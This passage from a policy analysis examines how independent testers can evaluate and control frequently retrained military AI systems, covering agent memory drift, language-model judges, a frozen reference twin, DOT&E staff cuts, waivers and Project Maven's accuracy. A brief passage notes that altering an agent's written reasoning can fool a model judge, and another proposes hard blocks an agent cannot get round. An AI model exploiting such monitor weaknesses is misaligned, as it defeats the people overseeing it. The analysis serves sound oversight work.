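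The system also identifies the gaps in its own picture. If it wrongly classifies an area as empty, it won't flag that area for a search, and the picture will seem complete. Testers would need trackers on every ship in the exercise to compare the picture with the ships' actual positions.

Freezing the version doesn't solve this, because the system's memory keeps changing during use. Suppose that at 2 a.m. it detects a slow ship and infers that it is a fishing boat. A new officer takes over at 8 a.m. and finds "fishing boat" in the operational picture, with nothing to show that this was a guess. The system may also use the guess in later decisions, such as whether to request an aircraft to check the ship. After three weeks at sea, its memory holds thousands of such entries that were not there during the test. The weights, software and version number haven't changed, so nothing prompts a new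 test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested condition, but it would remove the main reason for having the system.

Small differences between runs also grow, because each step depends on the last. If each step had a 98% chance of matching the previous run, only 36% of 50-step runs would match at every step. Testers therefore have to repeat each scenario many times and report the spread of results.

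### What testers can still claim about an agent

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim such as "the system maintains an accurate picture", but could support narrower ones as the methods mature. For the task group, testers might approve the agent only as an adviser, in named waters and with a fixed list of sources. They could judge its steps as well as the final picture, and count a correct answer reached by ignoring a radar as a fault. A separate program could block certain actions, such as deleting a ship from the picture without an officer's consent. Like the drone's height limit, this rule would still work after the supplier replaced the model, as long as the agent couldn't get round it.

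Reading thousands of steps by hand would take too long, so some researchers use another language model as a judge. This is useful for finding runs that deserve a closer look, but too unreliable for approving a system. The paper cites work in which rewording the marking instructions changed the verdicts, and in which altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positives by up to 90%. If the judge is a commercial model, its supplier may also replace it, and this year's scores will not be comparable with last year's.

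A "frozen reference twin" could show how much the agent's behaviour has changed since its test. The navy would keep a copy with the original model, settings and starting memory, and regularly feed it a sample of the inputs that the working system received at sea. If the two used to agree on 95% of ships and now agree on 80%, somebody should investigate. The working system might be right in many of the disagreements, since it has accumulated information that the twin lacks. The comparison also fails if the twin requests an aircraft report that the working system never requested, because no recording of that report exists.

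The twin also depends on the supplier. If the supplier retires the model, the navy can no longer run the twin, and it loses its reference just as the new version starts using a memory full of the old version's guesses. The navy would need to test the new version with a copy of the memory from the system at sea, because a test with an empty memory would not show how it handles those guesses. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep the old model running at least until that test was over.

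## Whether independent testers can still delay or stop an update

A contract can keep an old model running until a test is over, but testing is a check on updates only if a bad result can hold back the new model. American operational testers have never had a veto over fielding, but the Department of Defense must wait for a report from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) before a major programme enters full production. That requirement gives a programme manager who expects a bad report a reason to fix the system first.

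Retraining a model involves no production decision, so nobody has to wait for independent testers before doing it. Frequent updates could therefore weaken independent testing without anyone intending it. Test reports may arrive after the army has replaced the version they describe, programme offices may class updates as routine, and developers may end up testing their own work. Officials can also weaken testing deliberately by waiving the rules or cutting the testers' staff, but somebody has to sign an order to do either.

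### Reports that arrive too late

The Pentagon does not appear to publish a list comparing the version in each test report with the version in service when the report came out. Such a list would show how often the tested version had already been replaced. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures, suggests how large the gap can be. The last public figures for Maven's accuracy date from 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was developing its Maven software in 90-day cycles. At that pace, the corps would have completed about eight cycles in the two years since.

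A late report still has some use. If it shows that version 1 mistook buses for tanks, testers can check version 7 for the same fault in an afternoon. But they can no longer delay version 7, because crews are already flying with it. They would have to persuade a commander to give it up, which is probably harder than persuading one to wait.

### Updates classed as routine

An auditor could take 50 updates that programme offices had treated as routine and test the old and new versions on withheld pictures. If ten of the new versions scored several points lower on an important type of vehicle, programme offices would be treating changes that needed a field trial as routine. No such audit appears to be public, and Lugo and Davis based their warning about this mistake on written guidance alone.

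There is more evidence about programmes that DOT&E does not oversee at all. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier, the pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they worried that the services could use this pathway to avoid operational tests.

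Their concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any service has done so. Finding programmes that switched to the middle tier shortly before a difficult test would be much better evidence. Some of the other 95 efforts may be small prototypes that don't need attention from senior Pentagon officials. But they could easily include a cheap drone whose model is often retrained, and its price would be a poor guide to how much testing it needed.

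### Developers who test their own work

In a software factory, developers run most of the tests and independent testers check the results. The most useful figure would be how often independent testers repeat a developer's test and get a clearly worse score, but it does not seem to be public.

Testers need data to repeat their work, and in 2025 DOT&E's staff lost access to much of theirs for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. An order to end contractor support cut the staff off from that data, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). A software factory releasing every two weeks would have released about four versions in that time. GAO has since asked whether the department needs its own store of test data.

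### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The Department of War strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by law. Lopez reported that other obstacles to AI projects can be escalated to the deputy secretary. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires, but few of those legal requirements apply to a retrained model.

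| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test and DOT&E report before full production of a major programme | Law | No |
| DOT&E's approval of the plan for that test | Law | No |
| Follow-on operational test after a modification | Department instruction | Apparently |
| Test pictures that developers cannot see | Department manual | Apparently |
| Regression tests after each retraining | Department manual | Apparently |
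| Senior review of a substantially changed autonomous weapon | Department directive | Apparently |

The strategy's wording is broad enough to cover the last four rows, but it leaves unclear whether the board can set aside rules that DOT&E oversees. DOT&E's director reports to the secretary, not to the under secretary who runs the board, so he would have grounds to object. If the board does have this power, version 1 of a major drone programme still gets a test that the board cannot waive, but the board could waive any test of the next 25 versions at any monthly meeting.

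No specific waiver by the board appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that it has granted none, because the strategy does not require it to publish its decisions. Some waivers would do no harm. Even an essay in War on the Rocks that strongly criticises the department's capacity for testing AI describes many of the old barriers as long overdue for removal. To judge the board, Congress would need a list of the tests the board waived and a record of how well the systems affected later performed. Even that list would omit any test that a programme manager dropped without asking, assuming the board would agree.

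### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and to test AI systems for reliability and other qualities. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A drone that loses 25 points of recall in snow would have trouble meeting that definition, but the memorandum sets no minimum score.

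The rule on deploying new models within a month comes from the January strategy. War on the Rocks wrongly attributes it to this memorandum, which contains no 30-day deadline for deployment. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement for "rapid onboarding" of new models. Standard methods for testing AI were due on the same day, so the president's deadlines did not put adoption ahead of testing. But by then the January strategy had already been pushing deployment for nine months.

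The secretary of war must submit the test methods through the director of the National Security Agency, together with the director of national intelligence. The memorandum does not mention DOT&E. The NSA's security expertise should help against tampering and data poisoning, but the agency is less obviously the right one to work out how a tired crew responds to false boxes. War on the Rocks also points out that nobody received responsibility or money for the testing itself.

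One provision of the memorandum could give testers more power over commercial models. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Replacing the model behind the logistics tool would surely be a material modification, so the government could refuse the new version until testers had compared it with the old one. But the memorandum doesn't require a test before approval, so an official could also approve the change without one. The provision also doesn't apply to a government factory that retrains its own model.

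### The cut to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, months before the board existed, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. It claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year, and it ended contractor support within seven days. After 60 days, the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

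Most of the claimed saving must come from contracts and other spending. Even if each lost civilian post cost $250,000 a year, cutting the authorized total by 96 posts would save only $24 million a year. The loss of outside analysts may therefore have mattered as much as the loss of staff.

Published figures for the office's size before the cut differ, probably because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a defence official's count of 94 staff, including 82 civilians. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts.

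| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had recovered some posts, mostly in cyber and space. The land area, which would probably cover an army's drone, had five posts, down from 19. The office also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times, months after the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI. Whoever takes over the directorate's work may know less about retraining models.

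The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided that they no longer needed oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List* links the shorter list to the shortage of analysts. That is plausible, since ordinary turnover had not caused such a large drop in the previous four years. Programmes that left the list still have to follow the department's testing policy, but the service that wants the weapon now supervises the testing alone.

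The remaining staff have a heavier load even though the list is shorter. According to GAO, posts in the four warfare areas fell from 62 to 28, so programmes per post rose from about 4.3 to 6.2. Action officers told GAO that they had been given more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for a drone that must fly through jamming. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, though they had also streamlined some processes.

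The office lost seniority as well as staff. According to Military Times, its senior civilian deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, and lower-grade staff took over their duties in addition to their own. Higher rank helps a tester who wants to delay a release, because the tester may have to argue with a general who wants it that week.

The cut in testing staff is the best-documented loss of independent testing, and it was deliberate. Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Frequent updates make the effects of the cut worse, because each new version adds work for the remaining staff, but the updates did not cause the cut.

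GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not confirm any cases of this. Such cases would be hard to find, because an office that watches fewer tests will also document fewer faults. Testing a sample of the programmes that left the list, alongside similar ones that stayed on it, would provide better evidence.

### How Congress responded

Within weeks of the cut, Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), and Senator Jack Reed called it "reckless and damaging". Congress then required the secretary, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties, but did not set a number of staff. Lawmakers also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law. The department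 had not delivered it by May.

On 12 August 2026, members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth again, complaining that the department had still not produced the analysis behind the cut. The department had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the internal review. The members asked for that body's studies, the criteria for removing programmes from the oversight list, and the department's plan to cover the missing expertise, all by 26 August.

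They also complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Outsiders would normally look in those reports for updates that failed testing, so without them it is harder to tell whether testers still stop any.

GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Such a requirement would fill a gap. To cover retrained models, Congress would also have to define which updates require oversight. Otherwise, DOT&E could oversee a drone's first version without being told about later ones.

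### Maven's missing measurements

Maven is a useful case because its use has grown enormously while public evidence of its accuracy has not. In figures that appear to originate in a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, it correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in XVIII Airborne Corps. A newsletter article, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, repeats these figures and adds that the training data came disproportionately from deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere.

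The figures are hard to interpret without the test conditions. If Maven and the analysts had each examined 20 objects, a 24-point gap could easily be due to chance, but with 100 objects each it almost certainly would not be. It is also unclear whether the 60% figure reflects missed objects, wrong labels or both.

Older figures show why that matters. A week into its first combat trials, Maven identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the system's early detections were wrong. Both could be true, because a model that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 100 rocks as vehicles has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

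Later official figures are mostly about speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, said the best measure of the programme's year was how quickly it processed images. The processing delay had improved by 80%, according to The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. In May 2025 he reported that a targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figure. The programme may well have recent internal results, but reporters can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests because the project has been exempt for years, according to Kraus.

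Supporters could reasonably argue that Maven was worth fielding even at 60% accuracy. If analysts had time to look at only 5% of the pictures, at 84% accuracy they would find about 4% of all the objects. A model that processed every picture and found 60% of the objects would find about 14 times as many. The comparison with human analysts is most relevant where Maven replaces a person's careful review, which faster targeting makes more likely. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that language models had raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the military's ability to cross-check was eroding. If 20 analysts shared 5,000 targets over an eight-hour shift, they would have less than two minutes for each.

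In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven's main software a formal long-term programme and ordered its transfer to the CDAO, which must report monthly on how fast the department's main AI projects deploy. The CDAO could publish an accuracy figure for each Maven release alongside the speed figures without revealing what the system is designed to detect.

### The case that testing has improved

Modern testing can catch more faults than older methods in some respects, as some developers would argue. Suppose an automated suite has a 30% chance of catching a particular fault in each fortnightly release. After six releases, or about three months, it has an 88% chance of having caught the fault. A yearly trial with an 80% chance would do worse and take longer. But the suite's chance of catching the fault grows this way only if each release gets somewhat different tests. If the suite uses the same images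 every time and none shows a caged turret, it will miss any fault specific to caged turrets in all 26 releases that year.

Closer contact between testers, users and developers has clearer benefits. In the exercises that Probasco studied, testers and evaluators worked beside soldiers and programmers, starting with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. A test team that came only once a year might never have seen the algorithm used in that weather.

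Probasco's account relies largely on interviews with people who built or used the system, and she does not publish the system's accuracy. The exercises served as the project's operational tests, but a commander who wants a system to succeed is not an independent judge of it. The commander assessed progress by how efficiently the corps found and struck targets, so a faster system that made more labeling errors could have looked like an improvement. Releases were ninety days apart, which left time for a full exercise with each one. If releases came every two weeks, there would be about six versions for each exercise.

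GAO also favours involving testers early, and in December 2025 it criticised the Pentagon for largely failing to require this in its policies for major and middle-tier programmes. By August 2026 the department had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Congress. It had therefore cut the old form of oversight before fully adopting early tester involvement.

The old process also had serious faults. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after rifles jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Even then, independent findings didn't always lead to changes. The Army, for example, neglected test results on Patriot before 2003. Critics of today's arrangements should therefore not assume that every warning used to stop a weapon.

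The 2025 cut in testers has not clearly made the Pentagon faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and suggested that requiring mature technology could speed up delivery. It is too early to judge the cut by these results, since most large programmes began years before it. But having fewer software testers would not prevent delays caused by hardware problems, such as an unreliable drone motor.

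### Tests that still hold systems back

Testing delayed at least one AI product in 2026. ChatGPT waited months to join GenAI.mil, and security tests took up part of that time. These were not operational tests, so the case mainly shows that an army will wait for a test if a product must pass it before being allowed to connect to the army's network. A retrained drone model in an approved pipeline already has permission to connect.

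NGA has a pilot scheme that is closer to a performance check, because it examines the models themselves, which a security authorization does not do. The agency announced the scheme in August 2024 to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, 2024). It has since accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme, using formal criteria and a standard document that describes each model, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says*. Two models are very few, and an agency that accredits its own model is not fully independent.

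Accreditation would restrain updates only if a retrained model lost it and had to be accredited again. The drone's factory could build this rule into its pipeline by requiring a digital signature from the service's test agency, as well as its own, before releasing new weights. If version 9 failed on missile launchers, the testers would withhold their signature and the ground stations would reject the file. A commander could still overrule the testers in an emergency, but he would have to do so under his own name, and the pipeline would record it.
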